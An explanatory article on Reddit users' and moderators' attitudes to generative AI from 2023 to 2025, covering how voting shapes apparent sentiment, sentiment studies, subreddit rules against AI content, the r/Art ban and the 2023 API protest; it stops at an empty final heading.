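# Hostility to generative AI on r/technology and other large subreddits, 2023 to 2025

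## How r/technology and Reddit's largest forums work

Between 2023 and 2025, several of the largest general forums on Reddit, an American discussion website, became known for hostility to generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT and Midjourney that produce text, images, audio or video. On r/technology, a forum for technology news, users dismissed AI progress as hype, objected to AI art and to companies copying their posts as training data, and distrusted executives such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. Most of the evidence for this reputation is posts, comments and votes, and the way Reddit collects and ranks them strongly affects how hostile a forum looks.

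### Subreddits, moderators and scores

Steve Huffman and Alexis Ohanian founded Reddit in 2005. When the company filed to sell shares in February 2024, it counted 76 million daily visitors and more than 100,000 communities, according to OPB's *Meet RDDT* (2024). Any user can start a community, or subreddit, which has its own subject and rules and a name that begins with "r/". Its founder and the volunteer moderators the founder appoints do most of the governing, according to *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* (2025). Moderators write the rules, delete posts and ban people. Reddit's employees, called administrators, rank above moderators and can demote a whole forum, as they did with r/technology in 2014.

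Reddit's content policy attributes a community's culture to both the rules that moderators enforce and the votes that users cast. These can reflect the wishes of quite different people, since a rule against AI images may come from a dozen moderators, while the upvotes on a complaint about AI images come only from users who chose to vote.

A discussion starts with a post. A link post is a headline that points to an outside page, often a news article, and a text post has a body that the user wrote. Other users comment on the post and reply to one another's comments, so the thread branches. Anyone with an account can vote a post or comment up or down. Its score, the number of upvotes minus downvotes, helps determine how prominently Reddit shows it. Votes also count toward a running total on the author's profile, called "karma". *Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement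 Learning* (2025) notes that some subreddits refuse posts and comments from accounts with too little karma. A newcomer with an unusual opinion may therefore be unable to post it.

r/technology consists overwhelmingly of link posts. The clearest sign of this is a by-product of research on something else. Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025), in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, gathered 1.9 million posts from 39 subreddits and kept those that contained an AI keyword, had at least five words and had some text in the body. They also dropped deleted and removed posts. r/technology went into this procedure with 128,322 posts and came out with 13. The keyword test must explain part of the fall, since plenty of technology news has nothing to do with AI, and deletions explain some more. But if only one post in a hundred had mentioned AI, and moderators or users had deleted half of those,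 about 640 would still have remained. The likeliest explanation for the rest is that r/technology's posts are headlines with nothing written underneath. The opinions of its users are in the comments and the votes, and a researcher who collects only text posts will miss nearly all of them.

### Default subreddits

The largest forums owe part of their size to a system that Reddit has since abandoned. Administrators kept a list of default subreddits, and the site automatically subscribed every new account to them. Visitors who had not logged in saw posts from the same subreddits. According to *She's Reddit* (2018), a place on the list brought a forum many new subscribers. Activity on r/politics fell steeply after it was removed from the list in 2013.

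In May 2014 Reddit doubled its list of default forums from 25 to 50. The additions, which the Daily Dot printed, included r/Art, r/Futurology, r/space, r/dataisbeautiful and r/philosophy. Reddit ended the default system in two steps in 2017. In February a new feed, r/popular, replaced the default forums on the front page for logged-out visitors (Engadget, *Reddit mixes up its front page with new 'r/Popular' subreddit*, 2017). On 31 May Reddit stopped subscribing new accounts automatically and offered them a longer list of popular forums to choose from.

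By then r/technology had been off the default list for three years. In April 2014 two users discovered that its moderators were running software that silently deleted any post whose headline contained certain words, including "Bitcoin", "Snowden" and "net neutrality". Administrators removed the forum's default status on 17 April. Reddit's communications director, Victoria Taylor, told the BBC that the moderators had "lost focus of what they were there to do" (*Reddit downgrades technology community after censorship*). Taylor left open a return to the list, but Reddit did not include r/technology when it added forums the following month.

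"Default" is a loose label for r/technology between 2023 and 2025, because the forum had lost that status about nine years earlier and no forum had it after 2017. "Former default" is accurate for r/technology, r/Art and r/Futurology.

These forums grew so much that membership figures need dates. When r/technology lost its front-page place in April 2014, it had more than 5 million subscribers and about ten moderators, according to Alfonso's Daily Dot article *Meet Reddit's newest 'front page' community, r/futurology*. Administrators replaced it with r/Futurology, which had 163,000 subscribers and 28 moderators. By June 2023, Business Insider put r/science, r/gaming and r/todayilearned above 30 million members each, r/Art, r/books and r/space above 20 million, and r/dataisbeautiful above 10 million. r/Art had 22.3 million members on 27 November 2025. The 88 most popular subreddits had between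 5 million and 40 million subscribers each in June 2023, according to Fortune (2023). r/technology almost certainly belonged to that group, since it had passed 5 million nine years earlier.

Subscriber counts don't show how many people read a forum. In June 2023, 7,266 subreddits joined a protest over the price of Reddit's API, which outside programs use to read posts and comments. Those subreddits had 2.6 billion subscribers in total, but Reddit had 76 million daily visitors a few months later. One person can subscribe to dozens of forums, and someone Reddit subscribed automatically in 2014 may never have opened the forum.

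### How a thread forms

When a user submits a news story about an AI company to r/technology, as a link with a headline, several things have to happen before many people see it.

Moderators' automated filters can remove a post within seconds, and readers may never learn that it existed. In 2014, r/technology's filter covered about 50 terms, and the moderators had also kept the word "Tesla" out of headlines for three months before users noticed. After the scandal, the moderators made their filter settings public, but they still decide what the forum can discuss before anyone votes on it.

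Reddit ranks posts by their age, their ratio of upvotes to downvotes and their total number of votes. A new post that quickly collects upvotes rises, so more people see it and some of them upvote it too. A few early downvotes can sink a post before most members have a chance to vote on it. The handful of people who browse new submissions can therefore have far more influence than the thousands who arrive later.

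Most of these voters are judging a headline. In *Consumers and Curators* (2017), a study of browsing and voting across Reddit, users voted on 30,421 of 41,540 posts (73%) without first opening the linked content or the comments. Heavy voters were no more likely to do this than light ones. The data are old and not specific to r/technology or AI, so the percentage may well be different now. Still, a high score on a link post is better evidence that people liked the headline, or wanted others to see it, than that they had read the article and agreed with it.

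A successful post then appears in subscribers' personal feeds and can reach r/popular and r/all, which collect high-scoring posts from the whole site. People who have never visited r/technology can comment and vote on it from there. The biggest threads, which journalists and critics tend to quote, may therefore be the least reliable guide to what the forum's regulars think.

Reddit shows the comments in a thread roughly in order of score. Few people read hundreds of comments, so most readers see mainly the highest-scored ones.

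This ordering can hide a large minority view. Suppose 1,000 people vote in a thread about a new chatbot. 600 of them dislike generative AI and 400 like it, and each upvotes every comment on their own side and downvotes every comment on the other. The thread has 20 comments, 12 hostile to AI and 8 friendly. Each hostile comment scores 600 − 400 = +200, and each friendly one scores 400 − 600 = −200. The 12 hostile comments therefore appear first, and a reader who stops after ten sees no friendly ones, even though 40% of the voters like generative AI.

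Hostile comments rank first even when the hostile majority is small. If a share *p* of *N* voters is hostile, a hostile comment scores *N*(2*p* − 1), which is above zero whenever *p* is above one half. With 51% hostile, the scores shrink to +20 and −20, but the order of the comments stays the same. Readers cannot infer the split from the score, because a comment also reaches +200 when 200 people upvote it and nobody downvotes it. Without downvotes, the hostile comments would score +600 and the friendly ones +400, so the hostile 12 would still come first.

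Real threads are messier than this. People vote on some comments and skip others, early comments have longer to collect votes, and a good joke can carry an unpopular opinion to the top. Minority views rarely disappear altogether. But a thread can look unanimous when its users are split 60 to 40, and readers can't tell from the ranking alone whether the users agree or are divided.

About half of the users in *Consumers and Curators* voted in fewer than 1% of their interactions with the site. The majority view in a thread is therefore only the majority view of those who voted, and people who read without voting could disagree with it or have no opinion. Huffman, by then Reddit's chief executive, made a similar point in December 2025 when he announced that the company would stop showing r/popular to new users. In The Verge's *Reddit’s CEO says r/popular ‘sucks,’ and it’s going away*, he describes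 the feed as a record of what the most active users like, which gives a "false impression of a singular Reddit culture". heise online's *More personalization* shows that he was promoting personalized feeds as the replacement, so he had a commercial reason to criticize r/popular, but the distinction between active users and all users still holds.

### What the headlines do

r/technology is a forum of links, so its commenters mostly react to whatever news users submit. This makes changes in their mood hard to interpret. Suppose, to continue with invented numbers, that 80% of comments are hostile under headlines about AI and layoffs, and 30% are hostile under headlines about AI and medicine. If both kinds of headline draw equal numbers of comments in a month, 55% of all comments are hostile. If the layoff headlines then draw four in every five comments, the figure rises to 70%. A chart of the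 forum's sentiment would show a sharp turn against AI even though nobody had changed their mind.

Users help determine which headlines appear, since they choose which articles to submit and upvote. People who dislike AI companies will presumably pick out the lawsuits and the layoffs, so a run of bad headlines can both result from users' hostility and prompt hostile comments. The cleanest way to separate a change in the news from a change in opinion would be to compare comments under similar headlines from different years. A plain average over all comments cannot separate the two.

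### Timeline, November 2022 to December 2025

- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **Late 2022:** Moderators of r/Art ban the artist Ben Moran over a picture that they take for AI work.
- **30 May 2023:** AI researchers and executives publish a one-sentence warning that AI could cause human extinction.
- **12 June 2023:** Thousands of subreddits go private in protest at Reddit's new API prices.
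- **21 March 2024:** Reddit's shares begin trading on the New York Stock Exchange.
- **January 2025:** More than 100 subreddits ban links to X, Elon Musk's social network, over a gesture by Musk that critics call a Nazi salute.
- **December 2025:** Huffman announces that Reddit will stop showing r/popular to new users.

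## What studies of posts and comments measured

Users of r/technology give their opinions mostly in comments, but most large studies of Reddit and AI collected posts. *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (Qi, Pan and colleagues, 2023) collected comments, and is the only study known to have measured sentiment on r/technology. Later studies are larger and cover longer periods, but nearly all of their material comes from forums devoted to AI products.

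### r/technology in ChatGPT's first six months

Qi and colleagues searched Reddit for terms such as "ChatGPT", "Midjourney" and "artificial intelligence". They gathered 33,912 comments from 388 subreddits, written between 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 8 June 2023. r/technology supplied 2,440 of them, more than any other subreddit except r/singularity, a forum about the idea that technological progress will run away from human control.

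The r/technology comments came from 1,864 people, about 1.3 comments each, so a few frequent commenters can't account for the result. On r/aiwars, where people argue over AI art, 249 people wrote 1,227 comments, nearly five each.

The researchers had GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, label every comment positive, neutral or negative. To check the labels, two of the researchers independently labeled 200 random comments and then settled their differences. Before they did so, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.63, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two people would agree on a third of the comments by chance, a kappa of 0.63 means that they agreed on about 75%.

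Against the final human labels, GPT-3.5 reached an F1 score of 0.7. F1 combines precision (*P*), the share of the model's labels in a category that are correct, with recall (*R*), the share of comments truly in that category that the model finds:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

When precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 0.7 means that both are 70%, so roughly three labels in ten are wrong. That accuracy is tolerable for comparing thousands of comments but poor for judging a single one. A random sample of 200 comments would also include only about 14 from r/technology, too few to show whether the model did better or worse on that forum's style of writing.

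With those caveats, negative comments outnumbered positive ones on r/technology, r/Futurology, r/aiwars, r/artificial and r/slatestarcodex, a forum for readers of the blog Slate Star Codex. Positive comments outnumbered negative ones on r/ChatGPT, r/OpenAI and r/singularity.

Subject matter probably explains part of the difference. Across all forums, comments leaned negative on the AI industry, AI art and job automation, and positive on writing prompts and using GPT models. About 46% of comments on r/ChatGPT fell under topics that leaned positive, while comments on r/technology were spread more evenly across the topics.

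Commenters on r/technology already leaned negative on AI in the first six months of ChatGPT, so "turn" is an awkward word for what happened there, because it implies an earlier period of approval. Qi and colleagues pooled those six months, so their average could hide a swing in early 2023, and they have no figure from before ChatGPT. Commenters may have become more hostile later, but the result is strong evidence against the idea that they welcomed generative AI in 2023 and soured on it in 2024 or 2025.

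The University of Rochester, where the researchers work, publicized a different finding, that the tech community is more divided over AI than the general public. This says little about r/technology. The researchers sorted the ten busiest forums into seven "tech-centric" ones and three others, and scored the comments with LIWC, a program that counts words in psychological categories. They then fitted a regression:

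Score = α₀ + α₁ · Tech + ε

α₁ is the difference between the average for comments from tech-centric forums (Tech = 1) and the average for the other comments (Tech = 0). It was 0.056 for positive emotion and 0.102 for negative emotion, so commenters on the tech-centric forums used more emotional words of both kinds. But r/singularity supplied 44% of the tech-centric comments and r/technology only 16%. The comparison group also doesn't represent the general public, since it consisted of r/Futurology, r/slatestarcodex and r/wallstreetbets, a forum for stock traders.

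### Three years of complaints about chatbots

The longest series on sentiment comes from Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*. They collected 668,063 posts from 20 subreddits between October 2022 and December 2025 and selected those that mentioned a particular company's models. They then used a language model to label each poster's stance toward the model mentioned. Overall, 38% of posts were negative, 20% positive and 42% neutral.

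The share of posts about OpenAI that were negative rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. Rahimzadeh and colleagues estimated the trend with the Theil–Sen method, which takes the median of the slopes between all pairs of weeks, so a few unusual weeks after a product launch barely affect the result. The median slope was 0.116 percentage points a week, or about 18.8 points over the 162 weeks, close to the observed rise of 19 points.

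It is unclear whether the extra complaints replaced only neutral posts or some positive ones too. In the fitted trend, positive posts fell only 1.3 points over the three years, which suggests that criticism replaced neutral discussion. But the paper also puts neutral posts at roughly 45% at the start and 33% at the end. That leaves positive posts at 28% in late 2022 and 21% in late 2025, so some praise seems to have disappeared too.

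The labels were better than those of Qi and colleagues, with an F1 of 0.82 on 150 posts that three people had also labeled. But the model overcounted negative posts. Its precision and recall imply that it labeled 51 of the 150 as negative, compared with 42 by the human majority. This overcounting inflates the share of negative posts, but it wouldn't make that share rise unless the overcounting grew over time.

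By contrast, posts about Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, became less negative. The share of negative posts fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27% in late 2025, while the share of positive posts rose from about 20% to 35%. The 22-point drop probably exaggerates the change, since the fitted trend shows a drop of 14 points. Only 88 posts qualified for the analysis in the 55 days before the release of Claude 3 in March 2024, or about 11 a week, so a single post could shift the weekly share by nine points. Still, the direction is clear, and it is hard to reconcile with a general revolt against AI on these forums.

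The 20 subreddits do not include r/technology. The researchers searched for forums by the names of AI companies and products, and found ones such as r/ChatGPT, r/OpenAI, r/ClaudeAI and r/grok. r/ChatGPT alone supplied 85.8% of the posts used to measure sentiment toward OpenAI's models, so the rise from 27% to 46% mainly reflects complaints from ChatGPT's own users.

Many of those complaints came from people who liked the product. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, the negative share was 10.3 points higher in the 46 days after the release than in the 46 days before. Users objected that the company had broken their writing and coding routines or taken away a companion. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 that November, the negative share fell by 4.3 points.

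In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) examined 4,898 posts from the week after GPT-5's release. Of these, 1,332 complained about the new model, the removal of GPT-4o or lost conversations. At least 406 of those complaints (30.5%) involved emotional support from ChatGPT or attachment to it. A sentiment classifier gives the same negative label to a user grieving for GPT-4o and one who wants OpenAI shut down.

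Forums devoted to a product may generally attract complaints about it. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that 36.7% of posts about Anthropic's models were negative on the forums devoted to Claude, against 28.7% elsewhere. People who use a product every day notice its faults, and its forum is the natural place to report them.

### From ethical objections to product faults

Dai and colleagues counted the topics in 137,154 posts on r/ChatGPT from December 2022 to November 2025, which helps to separate objections to AI from complaints about a service. They found the topics with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks texts down into recurring features, so they did not have to choose topics in advance. A language model then marked the topics in each post.

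Posts raising ethical, legal or copyright concerns fell from 2.3% in January 2023 to 0.7% in November 2025. Predictions about AI's future fell from 5.6% to 1.7%. Posts about privacy rose from 0.8% to 2.6%, as users confided more in the chatbot. Posts expressing frustration or hatred over product updates rose from 2.4% to 7.8%, but that rise is not statistically significant after correcting for testing 86 topics at once. Posts about AI's impact on society, its risks and its controversies hardly changed, going from 4.5% to 4.4%.

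The paper calls this "domestication", a term from the study of technology for how a strange new device becomes an ordinary household object. People had less reason to post about using ChatGPT for homework once it was no longer new.

About half of the daily posts on r/ChatGPT came from people who had not posted there before, so the figures compare different groups of people in 2023 and 2025. They don't show that users had settled their ethical doubts. A person who objects to OpenAI's use of copyrighted work also has little reason to spend time on r/ChatGPT, and may object on r/technology or in a forum for artists instead.

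### Why trust came out ahead of distrust

Pessianzadeh and colleagues found more favorable attitudes. Of the 230,576 posts from 39 subreddits that passed their filters, 31% expressed trust in generative AI, 26% distrust, 41% neither and 1% both. The filters removed all but 13 of r/technology's posts. The study has since appeared in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, according to Drexel University's *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?*

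The researchers defined trust as willingness to rely on a system in the expectation that it is reliable, competent and well-intentioned, and distrust as active suspicion rather than just an absence of trust. Five paid annotators labeled each of 2,690 posts, and the researchers kept the 2,227 on which at least three agreed. GPT-5.1 then labeled the full collection. It recognized distrust and trust well, with F1 scores of 0.89 and 0.84, but scored only 0.60 on posts that expressed neither. Trust's five-point lead is small compared with these errors, so it is safer to describe trust and distrust as about even.

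For studying r/technology, the filters are a bigger problem than the labels because they dropped link posts. r/Futurology, another former default subreddit with plenty of news, went from 41,684 posts to 893. r/ChatGPT kept 109,448 of its 402,353 posts and supplied nearly half the final data. The researchers had picked a fairly broad range of forums, but the filters left a sample dominated by people describing their own use of chatbots. Only about one post in 17,700 came from r/technology, too few to change the totals even if every one had expressed distrust.

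These results differ from those of Rahimzadeh and colleagues partly because the two studies labeled posts differently. Rahimzadeh and colleagues told their model to call a post neutral unless its author explicitly praised or criticized the system, so a post sharing a handy prompt counted as neutral. Pessianzadeh and colleagues asked whether a post expressed any level of trust, which includes milder approval. Their data also stop in June 2025, two months before the uproar over GPT-5. The choice of forums can't explain the difference, since r/ChatGPT dominates both collections.

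| Study | Period | Material | From r/technology | Main balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Nov 2022 – June 2023 | 33,912 comments, 388 subreddits | 2,440 comments | r/technology more negative than positive |
| Rahimzadeh and colleagues | Oct 2022 – Dec 2025 | 668,063 posts, 20 subreddits | None | 38% negative, 20% positive |
| Pessianzadeh and colleagues | Nov 2022 – June 2025 | 230,576 posts, 39 subreddits | 13 posts | 31% trust, 26% distrust |
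| Dai and colleagues | Dec 2022 – Nov 2025 | 137,154 posts, r/ChatGPT only | None | Fewer ethical objections |

Trust is also narrower than approval. Of the posts that expressed distrust, alone or mixed with trust, about 88% concerned unreliability, and only about 16% suggested that AI had harmful intentions. In Drexel University's account, Pessianzadeh says that people mostly asked whether the systems work and whether they could rely on them. Someone on r/technology might object to image generators because they believe the tools work well enough to replace illustrators, and a scale built around reliability has no obvious way to record that objection.

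GPT-5.1 guessed from each post what kind of person had written it. Software developers, academics and business leaders expressed more trust than distrust, while members of the general public expressed more distrust. People who identified themselves mainly as users of AI were about evenly split. r/technology's commenters may resemble the general public more than the users in this respect if they mostly read about AI companies in the news, but no one has tested that.

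### Reddit and the American public

Survey data suggest that r/technology's negative lean was not especially unusual. The Pew Research Center regularly asks US adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then rose to 52% by the summer of 2023. It was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, when only 10% were more excited than concerned.

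The jump came in roughly the same months that Qi and colleagues collected their comments. By mid-2023, r/technology leaned the same way as the country, and the enthusiasts of r/singularity and r/ChatGPT were the exceptions. The comparison is loose, because Pew asked about feelings toward AI in daily life, while Qi and colleagues classified the tone of comments. Pew's worried respondents may include people who aren't hostile to AI companies, and some sarcastic comments may come from people who aren't worried.

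Pew's figures also changed little after 2023, while negative posts about OpenAI kept rising into late 2025. The later rise may therefore reflect users' complaints about a product more than a change in what people think of AI.

Dai and colleagues note that Reddit's users skew young, male, white and educated. This may make opinion of AI across the site more or less favorable than in a national survey. It can't easily explain why r/technology and r/ChatGPT leaned in opposite directions in the same six months, unless the two forums attract quite different groups of Reddit's users. People choose a forum because of what they already like or dislike, and that choice probably matters more here than age or education.

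### After June 2023

Searches found no later study of sentiment in r/technology's comments. Chen, Khoei and Singh (2026), in *Exploring Public Converse on AI via Reddit*, analyzed topics and sentiment on what they call AI-related subreddits, a description that suits r/ChatGPT better than a general news forum. So no published series shows whether r/technology's comments became more negative, or by how much, during the two and a half years in which its reputation for hostility grew.

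*The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of what Reddit users wrote about data centers, comes closest to measuring a rise in opposition to AI on Reddit. It reports that posts and comments against the centers grew faster than those in favor over 86 weeks, and that the gap widened. Complaints about water use appeared in 2025. The paper cites two statistical tests as evidence of a persistent trend, but those tests show only that the numbers did not hover around a fixed average, which is also true of a series that drifts at random. The widening gap is better evidence. Opposition to data centers may not reflect hostility to generative AI itself, since a person can oppose a nearby data center and still use ChatGPT every day.

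## Rules against AI content, the dispute over scraping, and anti-AI communities

Moderators and users also showed their views by banning AI images, closing forums in protest and founding new forums for people who oppose AI. These actions are public and easy to date, so they help cover 2024 and 2025, which lack sentiment figures for r/technology. But many protesters were angry at Reddit or a particular moderator, and only some were angry at AI.

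### How AI rules spread

*AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2025) compares the published rules of 227,737 English-language subreddits that appeared in data collected in both July 2023 and November 2024. A language model identified which subreddits had a rule about AI, and its labels agreed closely with those of human coders. The number with such a rule rose from 1,348 (0.6%) in July 2023 to 2,808 (1.2%) in November 2024.

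Large forums adopted AI rules far more often. Among the 2,278 forums in the largest 1% by subscribers, the share with a written rule about AI rose from 8.4% to 17.1% by the end of 2024.

Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023) reported in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* that 20% of the largest forums had AI rules in the summer of 2023. They found the rules with a simple text search, which they called imprecise, and counted a somewhat different set of forums, so comparing their 20% with the later 17% would wrongly suggest that AI rules became rarer.

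The November 2024 collection contained 4,458 separate rules about AI. The categories below overlap because a rule can ban most AI art and also permit pictures that a person has heavily edited.

| What the rule does | Share of AI rules |
|---|---|
| Bans AI content outright | 55.2% |
| Bans it with exceptions | 24.2% |
| Permits some uses | 18.5% |
| Requires users to disclose AI use | 18.0% |
| Requires posts to be AI-generated | 1.1% |

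The most common reasons given in the rules were low quality (13.2%), inauthenticity (11.9%) and low effort (11.1%). Ethics appeared in only 3.0% of them. Lloyd and colleagues suggest that practical worries about content may drive the rules more than ideological objections to AI. That may be right, but many moderators gave no reason, since the shares for all eleven reasons in the study add up to 57% and at least 43% of the rules therefore included none of them. A moderator who writes only "No AI" may think that image generators steal from artists, or may just be tired of removing low-quality images.

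Some of the rules have little to do with generative AI and don't necessarily show that moderators are hostile to it. Celebrity forums made up 18% of the forums with an AI rule, and 77% of their AI rules covered faked photographs, often ones edited by hand. Almost half of the AI rules in celebrity forums cited inauthenticity. If these forums supplied about 18% of all AI rules, they account for roughly three-quarters of the rules that gave this reason.

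About 57% of the AI rules that Lloyd and colleagues counted dealt with images or art, and under 7% mentioned text. Such rules matter less on r/technology, where nearly every post is a link to a news story. The researchers break down their totals by subreddit size and subject, so the totals don't show whether r/technology had an AI rule.

### Moderators' workload and members' wishes

A subreddit's ban on AI content may reflect its moderators' workload as much as its members' opinions. For their 2023 paper, Lloyd and colleagues interviewed 15 moderators who together ran more than 100 subreddits. The moderators complained that AI-generated posts were badly written, inaccurate and off-topic. Some feared that members would lose the human contact they came for, and others expected more spam and more convincing deception. Moderators checked suspicious posts for telltale signs, which took time and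 often misled them, but no detection software was reliable enough to replace these checks. The researchers recruited mainly from forums that already restricted AI content, so the interviews help explain the bans but don't establish how common these views were among moderators.

A rule can also be a sign of disagreement. Lloyd and colleagues point out that moderators often write rules after an incident. A forum whose members all dislike AI may never need a rule against it. This might be why emotional support forums seldom have AI rules, although their members presumably want to hear from real people.

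Moderators of r/interestingasfuck, a forum with 13 million members, removed a video of a parrot sheltering chicks from the rain as AI-generated after it had collected 12,000 upvotes, according to 404 Media's *Reddit’s ‘Interesting as Fuck’ Community Rules That AI-Generated Video Is Not Interesting*. Many commenters had already identified the video as AI. The moderators overrode a popular vote, though the upvoters may not have noticed that the video was AI-generated, or may not have cared.

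In 2025 a moderator of r/twinpeaks, a forum for fans of the television series, announced that the forum would accept AI content if users labeled it. Members responded by flooding the forum with "AI slop", a dismissive name for low-quality AI-generated content, including deliberately awful pictures and ChatGPT scripts. The moderators gave in after about two days and banned AI content. A former moderator told 404 Media (*Pissed-off Fans Flooded the Twin Peaks Reddit With AI Slop*) that she had proposed a ban twice in the preceding months and lost both votes. Before the protest, a count of subreddit rules would have made r/twinpeaks look tolerant of AI.

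### The r/Art ban

In the best-known case, r/Art moderators banned an artist who said the work involved no AI. In late December 2022, Ben Moran, a digital illustrator in Vietnam, posted *A Muse in Warzone*, a commissioned picture that had taken about 100 hours. Moderators removed it under the forum's rule against AI art. After the ban, Moran offered to send them the layered Photoshop file as proof.

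A moderator replied, "I don't believe you," in an exchange that Moran made public and Vice's *‘I Don’t Believe You’* reproduces. The moderator added that the picture looked so much like AI work that its origin didn't matter, and told Moran to "find a different style". Artnet News dates the post to 27 December, while Vice gives that as the date of Moran's tweet about the ban.

Hyperallergic's *Artist Banned From Subreddit Over Work Resembling AI Art* quotes r/Art's rule as "No 'AI' art, ever". PC Gamer's *Artist banned from art subreddit because their work looked AI-generated* gives another version, which lists AI alongside memes and filters as low-quality material. A moderator told Vice that the rule was about a year old. If so, r/Art banned AI pictures around the start of 2022, before DALL-E 2, Midjourney's open test version and Stable Diffusion made them easy to produce.

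The same moderator said the team didn't "necessarily have anything against AI Art", but people could make it so quickly that it would take over the forum. Moran objected more strongly and worried that AI art would destroy artists' passion for their work. Users who reposted the picture on other subreddits were therefore objecting to a false accusation, and many of them may have supported the rule.

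Moderators made r/Art private for most of 5 January 2023. They blamed "brigading", in which outsiders organize to flood a forum, and complained that Reddit's administrators had not helped. Hyperallergic reports that some users said moderators had temporarily muted them for criticizing the ban. The affair shows how far suspicion of AI had spread by the end of 2022, but the number of angry posts about it does not measure hostility to AI.

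### Accusations in art forums

Users of art subreddits rarely admitted using AI or accused others of it. *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (Matatov, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2024) covered 57 subreddits, of which 24 banned AI images and 33 had no rule on them. In 2022 and 2023, only 0.49% of image posts either came from a poster who admitted using AI or drew a comment alleging it. The true share of AI images was probably higher, since some posters must have used AI without admitting it or being accused.

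From each forum's creation to the end of 2023, authors admitted using AI in 5,998 posts and commenters alleged it in 4,375. In 87% of the accused posts, the author had not mentioned AI before a commenter did. Matatov and colleagues didn't try to establish which accusations were true, so some of the accused may have been in Moran's position.

Admissions of AI use peaked around August 2022 and then declined. Accusations rose at about the same time and stayed fairly high for longer. Posters may have lost interest in AI or learned to hide their use of it as others became less receptive.

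Accusations of AI use became harsher during 2023. Matatov and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of these comments and compared the first three months of the year with the last three. The negative share rose from 39% to 42% in forums that banned AI and from 28% to 51% in forums that did not. The forums without a ban had only 1,041 accused posts in the entire dataset, so their quarterly figures probably rest on a few hundred comments at most. The 23-point rise there is still hard to attribute to chance, but the three-point rise in forums with a ban could easily be noise.

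Matatov and colleagues suggest that anger may have risen faster where AI images were allowed because moderators in forums with bans kept AI posts under better control, or because norms changed in the forums without a rule. Commenters who can't report an image for breaking a rule may also attack the poster instead. However, the researchers checked only once which forums had bans, and some of the bans may have been new. If the angriest forums adopted bans during 2023, the difference between the two groups partly reflects which forums adopted bans.

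Bans also seem to have changed who stayed. In forums with bans, 8.6% of newcomers whose first image was openly AI-generated posted again after at least a month, compared with 23.5% of newcomers in general. In forums without bans, the two rates were nearly equal, at 17.8% and 18.7%. A forum that drives away people who like AI will look more hostile to it even if no remaining member changes their mind.

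In *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied 122,506 posts about AI from 80 creative subreddits between April 2022 and February 2025. Users mainly discussed how to get results from the tools, and discussion of ethics surged only around prominent events. The sample included forums devoted to AI art, which skews the result toward practical advice.

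### The API dispute of 2023

Reddit did not charge for its API until 2023. Independent developers used it to build phone apps and tools for moderators, and AI companies used it to gather training data. On 18 April 2023 Reddit announced that it would start charging. Huffman told The New York Times that Reddit's data was valuable and that "we don't need to give all of that value" to some of the world's largest companies for free.

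The charges also applied to the independent apps. Christian Selig, who developed the popular app Apollo, calculated that keeping it running would cost $20 million a year, and shut it down on 30 June. Reddit promised free access for academic researchers and moderation tools, and later exempted some apps for disabled users.

More than 7,000 subreddits went private or restricted posting on 12 June. Fortune named r/gaming, r/pics and r/todayilearned among them. It is unclear whether r/technology took part. Many subreddits reopened after 48 hours, but others stayed closed until administrators warned that they might replace moderators who refused to reopen. r/Art reopened but for a time accepted only pictures of the comedian John Oliver.

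The protesters said little about AI. Their demands included lower API charges for third-party developers, according to Fortune (2023). TechPowerUp's *Reddit Communities Go Private in Protest Over Policy Adjustments* (2023) quotes the notice on r/hardware, which said the forum had closed over "Reddit killing third party apps". The moderators of r/TechSupport published a long explanation about those apps and the needs of disabled users. In July, users of r/place, a shared canvas on which anyone can color a pixel, covered it with insults to Huffman.

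Reddit's management blamed AI companies, while the protesters blamed management. A user could agree with both complaints, wanting OpenAI to pay for data and Apollo to get it cheaply. But the forums that closed in June 2023 were objecting to Reddit's prices, so it would be a mistake to count them as protests against AI.

### Licensing deals and lawsuits

Soon after ending free access for AI companies, Reddit began selling it to them. It announced an agreement with Google in February 2024, worth about $60 million a year according to Reuters, and one with OpenAI in May 2024. The agreements allowed both companies to use Reddit's posts in their AI products. The users who wrote the posts received no share of the fees.

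How most users felt about these agreements is unknown. Neither led to a blackout like the one in June 2023, but that isn't good evidence of approval, because many moderators had protested then without success and had learned that Reddit might replace them if they kept a forum closed. Users who objected could delete old posts or leave, but neither act would show whether they were angrier at the buyer or the seller.

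In 2025 Reddit sued several companies that it said had taken its data without paying. It sued Anthropic in June, alleging that the company's software had kept accessing the site after Anthropic said it had stopped. In October it sued Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, and three data-collection companies that Reddit accused of extracting its posts from Google's search results. Reddit was protecting its sales of this data to Google and OpenAI, so the lawsuits were about who may profit from users' writing and don't show what the users wanted.

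The quarrel of 2023 recurred in September 2026, when Reddit, citing AI scraping, announced that it would close its RSS feeds, which let outside programs follow new posts (Constantin, 2026, *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping*). Reddit also plans to end public use of its API in March 2027 but keep its existing data agreements (MediaPost, 2026, *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements*). As in 2023, most complaints were about Reddit. Tsai (2026), in *Reddit to Remove RSS*, quotes the developer Jeff Johnson, who called the decision "user-hostile" and asked why Reddit had not simply set stricter limits on the feeds.

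### Forums devoted to opposing AI

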